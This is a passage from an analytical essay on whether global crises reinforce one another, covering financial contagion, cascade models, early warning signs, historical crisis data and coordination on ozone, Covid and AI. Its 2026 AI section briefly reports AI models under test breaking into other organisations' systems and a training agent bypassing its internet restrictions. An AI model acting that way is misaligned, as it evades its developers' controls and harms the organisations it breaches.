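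His correction may remove too much. If trouble in Brazil frightened investors away from all its neighbours at once, that would be contagion, but in the data it would look much like a common factor. But other details support his reading. When a primary election in August 2019 made Argentina's spread two and a half times as large in a month, Chile's barely moved. Regional stress most often involved Brazil, Mexico, Peru, Colombia and Panama, whose bonds international investors hold and trade heavily, rather than the countries with the weakest finances. A jump in the spread is also milder than a crisis. Peru took part in many of the regional episodes, and its spread stayed low compared with Argentina's or Ecuador's.

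### Conflicts and disasters since 2019

Armed conflict has increased. *UCDP* (2026), a summary from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, counts 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, up from the previous record of 61 in 2024. There were 59 in 2023 (*UCDP*, 2025). Thirteen of the 2025 conflicts were wars, the most since 1992 (a war is a conflict that kills at least 1,000 people in battle in a year). Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025. However, violence between non-state groups, such as drug cartels, killed about 14,500, the fewest since 2013.

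Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, also a record. Several of the eight were linked as parts of one widening confrontation involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States, the kind of spread that Homer-Dixon's group describes. Others, such as the clashes between Thailand and Cambodia, have no obvious link to it.

Disasters did not follow the same trend. EM-DAT's *2024 Disasters in Numbers* lists 393 disasters linked to natural hazards and 16,753 deaths for 2024. In 2025 there were 358 disasters and 16,607 deaths, compared with averages of 377 and 57,429 over the previous twenty years. The number of people affected and the economic losses were also below average. A few enormous events dominate the average death toll, and EM-DAT notes that 2025 had none. When 2004, the year of the Indian Ocean tsunami, dropped out of the twenty-year period, the average fell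 by about 8,000 deaths a year.

Better protection has helped as well. According to figures from the same database in SpaceDaily, storms killed 36,652 people from 2015 to 2025, down from 184,237 in the decade before. Three-quarters of the earlier deaths came from one cyclone, Nargis, which hit Myanmar in 2008. Flood deaths, which no single event dominates to that extent, fell from 66,043 to 55,423. A count of shocks would not show these declines in harm.

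Heat deaths are the large gap in these figures, because the database adds them about a year late and misses many altogether. Provisional studies estimate that European cities alone had 16,469 preventable heat deaths in the summer of 2025, almost as many as the database has recorded for all disasters worldwide that year. The Lancet Countdown, a research group that tracks how climate change affects health, estimates that heat killed 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021, 63 percent more than in the 1990s.

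Some countries suffered both armed conflict and a deadly disaster in 2025. The Peace Research Institute Oslo names seven countries with several armed conflicts that year: Myanmar, Israel, Afghanistan, Cameroon, Mali, Nigeria and Pakistan. The year's ten deadliest disasters happened in nine countries, including four of those seven: Myanmar, Afghanistan, Nigeria and Pakistan. If conflicts and deadly disasters struck countries at random, the expected overlap would be less than one country.

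The earthquake that killed at least 3,820 people in Myanmar in March 2025 struck during a civil war, but the war did not cause it. A more likely explanation for the overlap is that poor and populous countries are prone to both conflict and disasters, and that a government fighting several rebellions does less to enforce building codes or rescue survivors. In that case, the shocks coincide partly because of a shared cause, and the conflict makes the disaster deadlier but not more likely. Counting events would reveal the overlap but not the added deaths.

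### What each side can claim

Smith's comparison of crises with unrelated investments doesn't hold for government debt. A lender who had spread money across all eleven Latin American countries would have lost on every one in March 2020. Proponents of convergence can fairly say that chance does not explain why financial crises cluster, or how often disasters and conflicts coincide in some divided countries.

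There isn't yet good evidence that crises usually cause one another, since the best test so far points mostly to common causes. The Delannoy count also doesn't support the claim that shocks have become steadily more entangled. Ferguson and Drezner can cite its flat or falling curve after 2000, but the count stops in 2019 and doesn't account for severity. The number of conflicts has since reached a record, but a rise in one kind of shock is not evidence that different kinds coincide more often.

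A better test would extend the Delannoy count to the present and shuffle the years within each country, as Vallarino did with months, to see how many pairs chance would produce. The conflict and disaster records already run to 2025, but the data on economic crises that Delannoy and his co-authors used stop in 2019 and would need updating first.

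## Is there a threshold beyond which crises sustain one another?

Crises can cluster and then fade, so the strong argument also needs a critical mass, beyond which crises sustain one another. How near the world is to that point depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further crises that each crisis triggers.

### Counting the crises that follow

This invented table covers three systems: the economy, politics and technology. Each row gives the average number of further crises that one crisis directly sets off.

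| One crisis in | Sets off in the economy | In politics | In technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Politics | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Technology | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Ten economic crises, for example, would set off two more in the economy, four in politics and two in technology. Every row adds up to 0.8, so the reproduction number is 0.8. The first crisis leads to 0.8 others on average, which lead to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), then 0.512, and so on. Counting the first crisis, the total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 crises.

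The next table shows what happens when every link becomes weaker or stronger by the same proportion.

| Links | Reproduction number | Average number of crises in all |
|---|---|---|
| Half as strong | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| As in the first table | 0.8 | 5 |
| A tenth stronger | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| A fifth stronger | 0.96 | 25 |
| A quarter stronger | 1 | No limit |

Strengthening the links by a tenth adds about three crises, and strengthening them by another tenth adds nearly seventeen, because each extra crisis leads to more successors near the threshold. Weakening the links also prevents the most crises there. Weakening every link by a tenth cuts the total from 25 to about 7 when the reproduction number is 0.96, but only from 1.7 to 1.6 when it is 0.4.

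The length of a chain varies widely around these averages. If the further crises occur at random, 38 percent of crises set off no others even when the reproduction number is 0.96. The average of 25 comes from many short chains and a few very long ones. At exactly 1, a chain can last for any length of time, though chance would eventually end it. Even at 1.2, about two chains in three would die out by chance.

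The linked crises of the 1970s, of 2008 and of 2020 to 2022 all subsided, as they would if the reproduction number (the average number of further crises each crisis triggers) were below 1. But they would often have subsided even if the number were slightly above 1, and three cases are too few to tell 0.5 from 0.95.

The rows of a real table would have different totals. Suppose an economic crisis sets off two political crises on average, a political crisis sets off only 0.1 economic crises, and neither kind sets off its own kind. A chain that starts with one economic crisis still dies out, after 3.75 crises on average, because each economic crisis leads back to only 0.2 new ones (2 × 0.1). A diagram with many arrows leading out of one crisis is therefore weak evidence of critical mass, because the effects also have to lead back to that crisis strongly enough.

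### What repair does

A crisis that lasts longer has more time to set off others. If an unresolved crisis sets off a new one every ten months on average, then a crisis lasting eight months has a reproduction number of 0.8. Ending crises after six months would lower the number to 0.6 and halve the average chain from 5 crises to 2.5. If crises lasted ten months, the number would rise to 1.

Governments can also weaken the links. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933, many because depositors panicked when other banks closed. Federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and fewer than a hundred banks failed in any year until the 1980s. The Depression was far from over, so the insurance probably reduced failures by stopping panic from spreading, although the weakest banks had already failed.

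*Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events-planetary boundaries, crises, policrisis* (2025) links social and political events to the state of the Earth's systems through a table much like the one above, and treats resilience as pushing the entries towards zero. That would stop crises from spreading, but where the links are trade routes, it would also cut off the help that arrives along them.

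### A model fitted to thirteen years of events

Szymanski, Lin and colleagues tried to replace invented numbers with fitted ones in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013, published in a journal in 2015). They took 50 risks from the World Economic Forum's 2013 survey, in which more than 1,000 experts had rated the likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5 and named pairs of risks that influence each other. They linked two risks if even one expert had named the pair, which gave 515 of 1,225 possible links.

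They then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each risk had been active in each month from 2000 to 2012. In their model, an inactive risk can become active by itself or because a linked risk is active, and an active risk can end. They compare this to house fires in a city, where some houses catch fire on their own and others from burning neighbours. The model uses three fitted numbers to convert the experts' ratings into monthly probabilities that a risk will start, spread or continue.

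Including the links made the recorded history about 90 times as probable as in a version without them, a gain that was statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The likelihood ratings improved the fit far more. A version that kept the links but treated all 50 risks alike did much worse than a version with the ratings and no links.

Szymanski and his co-authors stopped risks in their model from starting by themselves, so that only contagion could keep a chain of crises going. A chain that began with a water supply crisis still had more than a 1 percent chance of lasting over 10,000 months, or more than 800 years. By a rough calculation, chains that get going in this model last at least 180 years on average.

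Yet the model world does not collapse. About 14 of the 50 risks are active in an average month, and the number usually stays between 8 and 19. As more risks become active, fewer remain to be triggered, while the active ones keep ending. Risks therefore persist much as a disease can persist in a population without infecting everyone at once. So even if crises did sustain one another, the outcome could be a permanently troubled world rather than a catastrophe.

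Szymanski and his co-authors also calculated each risk's *contagion potential*, the average number of other risks it sets off when it alone is active. Severe income disparity had the highest, followed by chronic government deficits, rising greenhouse gas emissions, water crises and failure to adapt to climate change. Cyberattacks were likely to occur but set off few other risks.

This ranking depends heavily on how the model works. The model uses a risk's likelihood rating to also determine how long the risk lasts, although the experts rated only likelihood. The table applies the paper's formulas to a risk linked to twenty others, all rated 3.

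| Experts' likelihood rating | Average duration | Other risks set off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.6 years | 2.0 |
| 3 | 12 months | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 0.03 |

A risk that experts consider likely therefore comes out as long-lasting, and a long-lasting risk as contagious. Four of the five most likely risks are also among the five most contagious. The links also run equally in both directions, so inequality's first place is as ambiguous here as in the Forum's own ranking. Inequality, deficits and emissions are stresses, not sudden events, so their high scores are weak evidence of whether one crisis sets off the next.

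### How the network changed by 2017

Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point*, repeated the exercise with the Forum's 2017 list and events up to August of that year. They compared the activity levels each network would settle at if nobody intervened. Most economic risks had become less active as the world recovered from the 2008 financial crisis, while illicit trade, large terrorist attacks and forced migration had become more active.

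About three-quarters of activations in both networks came from other risks, and the share rose slightly between the two editions. This is weaker evidence that crises set one another off than it appears, because the model assumes that each new crisis either started alone or was set off by a neighbour. It has no term for a shared cause, so it is likely to count much of the effect of any shared causes as contagion.

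The comparison between editions has a similar weakness. Experts linked 42 percent of possible pairs of risks in the 2013 network and 63 percent in the 2017 one, but between those editions the Forum cut its list from 50 risks to 30, partly by merging narrow risks into broad ones. A merged risk keeps the links of all its parts, so the network could have become denser even if the risks themselves had not become more connected.

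### When linked networks fail suddenly

In the three-system example, the total rises more and more steeply as the links strengthen, but without a jump. Physicists who study networks have found that dependence between two networks can produce a jump.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, imagine two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and each works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. When some stations fail, their computers stop. This cuts other computers off from the main body, so they stop too, and so do the stations paired with them. Failures spread back and forth between the networks until no more parts fail.

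If each part starts with an average of four randomly placed links, the main body of a single network shrinks gradually as parts fail at random, and disappears once 75 percent of them are lost. Two networks that depend on each other collapse after losing only 39 percent, when the share of parts still working drops suddenly from 31 percent to zero. A single network with the same damage would still have about 54 percent working.

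The collapse can also seem to be ending when it is not. In the paper's equations, the share of parts still working falls from 60 percent to 53, then 43, then 39 if 40 percent fail at the start. The losses shrink to about 1.5 percentage points in each of the seventh, eighth and ninth rounds, then grow again, and nothing works after the fifteenth. An official watching the first nine rounds could reasonably think the worst was over, although she would also have had those nine rounds to act.

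A few very well-connected hubs protect a single network against random failures. They become a weakness when networks depend on one another, because a hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected, easily isolated node in another.

In a version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2010, Buldyrev and colleagues cite the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 as a real case of power stations and their communication network causing each other to fail. The example is imperfect because the blackout began when lines from Switzerland failed and Italy lost much of its imported electricity.

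*Interdependent networks* (2010) finds that when fewer parts of one network rely on the other, collapse becomes gradual instead of sudden below a critical level of dependence. This suggests that measures such as installing backup generators could help. But *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) finds that in grid-like networks, where each part connects only to its neighbours, any dependence makes the collapse sudden. Power lines and pipelines are more like grids than randomly linked networks, though they have some long-distance connections.

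### Whether anyone can step in

In these models, no part can replace a lost partner. Real firms often find another supplier, and the best evidence on how much this helps comes from Ecuador. In *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026) used 2015 tax records to reconstruct who bought from whom among roughly 100,000 firms. They then simulated the failure of single firms and of several together, and compared the damage.

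In the shellfish trade, for example, the network's output falls by 6.5 percent if one cargo handler fails and by 0.2 percent if a smaller one fails. If both fail, output falls by 35 percent, because the remaining handlers can't take over the work.

Two firms that fail together rarely do much more damage than the sum of what each would do failing alone. Among two million randomly chosen pairs, only 0.14 percent did more than four times that sum, and most of those did little damage in total. On average, the joint damage was only 0.71 percent greater than the sum. But a targeted search found 28 pairs whose joint failure would wipe out more than 90 percent of national output. In the most extreme case, the separate losses added up to 0.36 percent and the joint loss was 94 percent, 257 times as much.

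Both sides can use these findings. Ordinary bad luck almost never hits a dangerous pair, which supports the view that crises merely add up. But a war or an earthquake hits many firms at once. A hundred damaged firms make 4,950 pairs, of which about seven would exceed the fourfold mark if the disaster struck at random. The huge losses are probably exaggerated, though. In the simulation, 64 firms could each cut national output by more than 80 percent by failing alone. It is hard to believe that any economy is so fragile, because managers improvise and governments arrange emergency imports.

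### Measuring the links

Nobody has measured how many further crises one crisis sets off across finance, politics, food and technology. The Ecuadorian data cover one kind of link in one country. Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger (2025), in *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure*, estimate another, the losses countries pass on to their trading partners. They fitted one parameter of their model to losses in the 2007 to 2009 recession, and the model accounts for 66 percent of the variation in losses among countries other than the United States.

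If India and Pakistan each lost 37.5 percent of their output, a direct loss of $1.74 trillion, the middle estimate from Gajewski and colleagues' model is a total world loss of $4.4 trillion. Each dollar of direct loss becomes about two and a half dollars in all, as it would with a reproduction number of 0.6. The estimate is probably too high, because they left out countries that gained during the recession and their model doesn't allow anyone to gain from another's losses. The model also can't be used to tell whether a threshold exists, because it assumes that a worldwide cascade is already under way and lets each country pass a loss back to its source only once, so the chain has to end.

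Even a fairly good measurement might not be much use. If researchers could show that the reproduction number lay between 0.65 and 0.95, the average chain could contain anywhere from 3 to 20 crises. The number would also change over time, falling when central banks lend freely or a vaccine arrives, and rising when a second shock comes while grain stores are empty. Even if a threshold exists in principle, societies could move towards and away from it every few months.

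### Warning signs

It may be possible to detect the threshold without measuring the links between crises. A ball in a shallower hollow returns more slowly after a push, and a system closer to its threshold likewise recovers more slowly from a disturbance. Researchers call this *critical slowing down*. Suppose a system keeps a fixed share of any disturbance from one month to the next. The table shows how it behaves as that share approaches 1, the point at which it no longer recovers.

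| Share of a shock left after a month | Months until a tenth is left | Usual swings, compared with a system that recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 times as large |
| 0.9 | 22 | 2.3 times as large |
| 0.99 | 229 | 7.1 times as large |

The share plays the same role as the reproduction number because it measures how much of one month's trouble carries over into the next. An observer can look for slower recovery, larger swings, and months that increasingly resemble the month before. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review, reports that many different kinds of system show such signs as they approach an abrupt change, which is why ecologists and climate scientists have adopted them.

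Early warning signs of a tipping point appear only when a system loses stability gradually, so they can't warn of a sudden shock such as a pandemic that hits a healthy economy. In some systems, they also appear too late to help. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that when a system has several interacting parts, the signs may emerge only very close to the tipping point.

*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes a model in which one system can tip another. In some cases, early warning signs work for the first system but not for the second. If crises behaved like that, a government might see a banking crisis coming but have no warning of the political crisis it set off.

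False alarms are as serious as missed warnings. Signs that researchers picked because they fit past collapses may fail to predict the next one, and the same doubt applies to Turchin's index. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tested the signs on honey bee colonies and found that they did not give useful early warnings. It cites an earlier study of signs that wrongly predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice. If the signs fail in beehives, where sensors can take readings all day, they are unlikely to do better with national statistics published once a quarter.

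Warning signs are less reliable when crises are rare. Suppose a sign appears before 80 percent of crises but also in 20 percent of quiet years, and a crisis follows one year in twenty. Over a hundred years, the sign would give 4 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so about 17 percent of alarms would be correct. That could justify a cheap precaution, such as inspecting the banks, but not an expensive one.

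Governments can also suppress the warning signs of a crisis while the danger grows. From September 2011 the Swiss central bank held the franc down against the euro, and for long periods the exchange rate hardly moved, so watching it for larger swings would have given little warning. On 15 January 2015 the bank abandoned this policy, and the franc rose by more than 15 percent in a day.

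## Do societies coordinate better or worse under pressure?

The convergence argument assumes that worsening trends weaken people's ability to act together, and Smith assumes the opposite. Each could be right about a different kind of pressure. Falling wages and rising debt develop over decades and give groups reasons to blame one another, while a flood gives everyone in a valley the same problem on the same day.

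### What followed 168 periods of crisis

Famous collapses are a poor guide to how often societies cope, because societies that cope get less attention. Turchin, Daniel Hoyer and a team of historians and archaeologists have built a Crisis Database to address this bias. They count a period of high risk as a crisis, so the database includes some in which the worst outcomes did not happen.

*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn 2024), a summary by the researcher who writes Existential Crunch, describes a study of 168 cases, ranging from city states to empires and from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century. The team collected about 250 cases and dropped those with too little evidence. For each remaining case, they recorded what went wrong, such as a civil war, the murder of a ruler or a fall in population, and any reforms that improved people's well-being or freedom,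 such as wider voting rights.

About half of the cases involved a civil war, but only about 5 percent ended in some kind of collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years. In most cases no reform followed, and severe crises led to no more reform than mild ones. The amount of pressure seems to have made little difference to how well governments responded, which is a problem both for the view that pressure improves coordination and for the view that it worsens it.

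Turchin's *End Times* gives bleaker figures, which Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) repeats. It finds that 75 percent of crises involved revolution or civil war and 60 percent led to the end of the state. The gap between 60 percent and 5 percent probably reflects different definitions. A state ends when a neighbour conquers it, but its people may go on farming, trading and paying taxes to someone else. Anglo-Saxon England ended in 1066, for example, but English society did not collapse.

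Reform followed 65 percent of the crises that included a revolution and 23 percent of the others. Some of this difference comes from how reform is defined, because revolutionaries who win usually rewrite the constitution. The pattern is also bleak evidence for cooperation, since the reforms came after the old order had broken down.

The published version, *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025), adds the finding that the outcomes are uncorrelated with one another, and concludes that no "typical" crisis exists. This bears on the convergence argument because, if disasters led to further disasters, societies that had a civil war should also have had more than their share of the other outcomes.

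Suppose a crisis can have fifteen bad outcomes, each with a one in four chance. If the outcomes are independent, about 86 percent of societies suffer between two and six of them. If they always occur together, a quarter of societies suffer all fifteen and the rest none. FJehn reports that the real severity scores form roughly a bell curve, which looks much more like the independent case.

The finding is limited because a yes-or-no record can't show whether a war made an epidemic deadlier, and because errors in coding old events can hide real correlations. For example, the entry for Cahokia, a city near modern St Louis, in Seshat's *crisis consequences*, part of the databank behind the project, mentions exhausted resources, floods and droughts. It adds that disease may have contributed, but without definitive evidence, and a coder had to record this as either a yes or a no.

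### Why some societies cope

Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, argue that the pressures in Turchin's theory weaken a society's ability to cooperate. Interest groups grow hostile to one another and to the government, people with entrenched privileges block changes that might help, and repeated shocks drain the treasury. A society already in that condition when a drought begins can't organise a response.

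Hoyer and colleagues' comparison of England and France partly supports the premise. Both countries went through the cold and failed harvests of the Little Ice Age, and both had political turmoil in the 1640s and 1650s. Between 1789 and 1870 the climate was milder, yet France had a series of revolutions while England, despite its many angry industrial workers, had reform. Hoyer and colleagues attribute this to lower pressures and a more capable state in England. They write that research to measure the strength of the effect is still under way, so for now the premise rests on comparisons of cases whose outcomes historians already know.

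The database team also compares England and Egypt after the Black Death. In England, wealth spread downwards and workers gained rights, while Egypt's rulers turned to repression. English elites did not choose to share, though FJehn presents the contrast as a difference in how elites behaved. Parliament tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level in 1351, but the law failed largely because landlords short of workers outbid one another. The historian Stuart Borsch has argued that Egypt's landholders were able to act as a bloc against the surviving peasants. If so, the elite that coordinated better did more harm, and English labourers benefited because their employers failed to coordinate.

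*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four of the rare societies that showed early signs of a major crisis but avoided the worst: early republican Rome, England during the Chartist campaign for working men's right to vote, Russia under Tsar Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era around 1900. All four adopted structural reforms, though repression and the exploitation of colonies sometimes also played a part.

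The Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute where Turchin works, points out that territorial expansion helped in all four cases. Rome could settle poor citizens on conquered land, and discontented Britons could emigrate. A government today can't do the same without attacking another country. The institute also reports that elites are least inclined to reform when reform is most needed, which is close to what the convergence writers fear.

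The relief could be short-lived. Assassins killed Alexander II in 1881, and Russia had revolutions in 1905 and 1917. The four cases are also successes picked in hindsight. A fair test would include attempted reforms that failed, such as the 1787 proposal by Louis XVI's ministers to tax the French nobility, which the nobles refused two years before the revolution.

### Practice with disaster

Evidence from the much more distant past favours the optimists. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) identifies 154 population downturns using radiocarbon dates from sixteen regions, covering up to 30,000 years. Archaeologists treat the number of dated remains from a period as a rough guide to how many people lived then. Populations that had been through frequent downturns shrank less in later ones and recovered better. Farmers and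 herders suffered downturns more often than foragers, but became more resilient over time.

This may reflect learning or selection. Populations destroyed by a downturn had no later downturns to measure, so the record over-represents those that were resilient from the start. Radiocarbon dates also cannot show whether people recovered by cooperating, storing more food or moving away. The recoveries took decades or centuries, so they offer little reassurance about the next ten years.

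### Ozone, the crash and the pandemic

In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and by September 1987, 24 countries had signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals responsible. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified it, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of those chemicals.

Conditions for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to cut ozone-depleting chemicals, were unusually good. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. American officials estimated that cuts would be worth the cost to the United States even if it acted alone. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out became more expensive as more countries joined. A fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the cuts.

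In October 2008, six central banks cut interest rates on the same day, and by December the US Federal Reserve had lent more than $500 billion to foreign central banks that were short of dollars. Both measures served the countries that took them. In November, leaders of the G20 group of large economies also promised not to raise trade barriers, but keeping that promise would lose them votes at home. Within months, World Bank researchers found that 17 of the 20 had introduced trade restrictions. Most of these were small, and nothing like the tariff war of the 1930s followed.

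Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and companies on two continents had vaccines ready by December. But by April 2020, about 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines and other supplies. Covax, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 and delivered fewer than half that number.

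These differences came from how much countries had to give up to cooperate, not from the size of the threat. Governments hoarded vaccines while Covid was killing millions of people, yet they cooperated on ozone loss decades before its worst harm was expected. A country can publish a genome and still use it, but each vaccine dose it gives away leaves one fewer for its own voters.

### The AI companies in 2026

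Developers of advanced AI have spent 2026 under a pressure that most of them acknowledge, which makes the year a test of how well they coordinate under it. They can take three kinds of step. A company takes a *unilateral* step whatever its rivals do, and a *conditional* step only if its rivals act too. A *binding* step carries a legal penalty for reversing it.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote that policy in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it will now pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy closely resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

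In July, employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies first responded by stopping some of their own work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended riskier training for several weeks.

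Each company made these pauses unilaterally and gave something up to do so, but each also had its own reasons to avoid another break-in. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would stop for the sake of everyone else. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, with restrictions on its hacking abilities. It was the first model that OpenAI had placed in its highest category of cyber risk.

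On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It proposes that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to doing the first. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (Yeni Şafak, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

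Altman's promise is the year's clearest case of one company's restraint prompting another's. If the race is a stag hunt, in which companies would hold back if they could be sure their rivals would too, then placing evaluators inside the companies is the right approach. But nobody committed to the second proposal, the one that would slow companies down. Competitors who agree to limit their output also risk breaking American antitrust law, so companies might need the government's permission to make such an agreement.

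A stronger test began a week later, on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its internet restrictions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company said it would halt all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI then shelved the October release of Astra's successor, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

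OpenAI's rivals did not pause. Anthropic had launched a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). By 7 October OpenAI's pause was only about two weeks old, so the company had barely begun to lose customers to those rivals.

### The governments in 2026

On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue whose next exchange is due by November (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis. A treaty banning most nuclear tests followed that summer. It took a near miss to bring about these agreements, and the hotline didn't require either side to give up any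 weapons. The incident channel likewise requires neither country to give anything up.

Four days later, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

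Legislators have passed binding rules on AI but kept them narrow. Since January, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither state limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, with detailed duties for systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. Those duties, the strictest binding step of the year, were to start applying on 2 August 2026. Less than a week before companies had to comply, an amending law delayed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

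The companies have at least begun to ask for penalties. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company in a prisoner's dilemma should want such rules, because they would let it be careful without falling behind. A company might also want them if it hoped that one national law would replace several stricter state ones.

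### Plans for when prevention fails

Most of these steps aim to prevent an accident. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies and governments have neglected how they would respond together after an accident. The leading developers' safety policies contain triggers, such as a test result that obliges the company to add safeguards, but each trigger applies only within one company. If a model copied itself onto outside computers, or a cyberattack disabled safety systems at a biology laboratory, the people who had to respond might never have discussed such an event with one another.

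According to Mengesha, this happens because readiness benefits everyone, while the company that prepares has to slow down, keep staff on standby or reveal how it makes decisions. Firms also prefer to keep their plans vague, because if they publish the conditions that would trigger a response, regulators and competitors can hold them to it.

He draws further support from laboratory games about climate change. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports one in which members of a group could pay into a common fund, and everyone lost money if the total fell short of a threshold. When players knew the threshold, fear of missing it made nearly all groups cooperate. Uncertainty about how much they would lose did little to reduce cooperation. When they did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed, because each player could hope that the group had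 already paid enough or fear that it never would.

This result weakens the strong convergence argument as a call to action. Nobody knows where the critical mass of crises lies or how close the world is to it. When the players were warned of a threshold whose location they didn't know, they failed to coordinate, even though all of them wanted to avoid the loss.

Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans for a set of scenarios. This does not depend on agreement about where the danger starts. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and officials would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing or government contracts, and those that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

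The July break-in gives some support for this. Hugging Face made it public on the 16th, and OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. A shared procedure might have saved some of those four days. Agreed procedures help people share information, but the pandemic suggests that they don't make anyone give up something they want to keep. Mengesha cites as a model the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report outbreaks quickly. They were in force in 2020, and governments still blocked exports of masks. The bond may therefore matter more than the register.

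### An index of how hard coordination is

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper mostly about why people still work long hours, uses a "Tragedy Index" to compare how hard it is to coordinate on AI and on older dangers. Dasdan lists five conditions that together produce a coordination failure: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a gain from defecting whatever others do, an outcome worse for everyone, and no easy way to enforce an agreement. He grades each condition as low, medium, high or extreme, worth 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 points. The index is the fifth root of the product of the five scores.

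The index is the fifth root of the product of five powers of ten, which equals 10 raised to the average of the five grades. Low counts as 1 and extreme as 4. The table converts his grades this way.

| Problem | Actors | Harm to others | Gain from defecting | Shared loss | Enforcement | Total | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmets in ice hockey | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Overgrazed common land | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
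| Nuclear rivalry | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Bank runs | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Climate change | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 1,000 |
| AI competition today | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 1,585 |
| Transformative AI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 3,981 |

Dasdan concludes that transformative AI, meaning systems at least as capable as people, is orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons or climate change. But his own figures make it four times as hard, and that gap comes from three grades out of a possible twenty. He also scores today's AI competition at about 1,000, the same as climate change, but his formula gives 1,585 for it.

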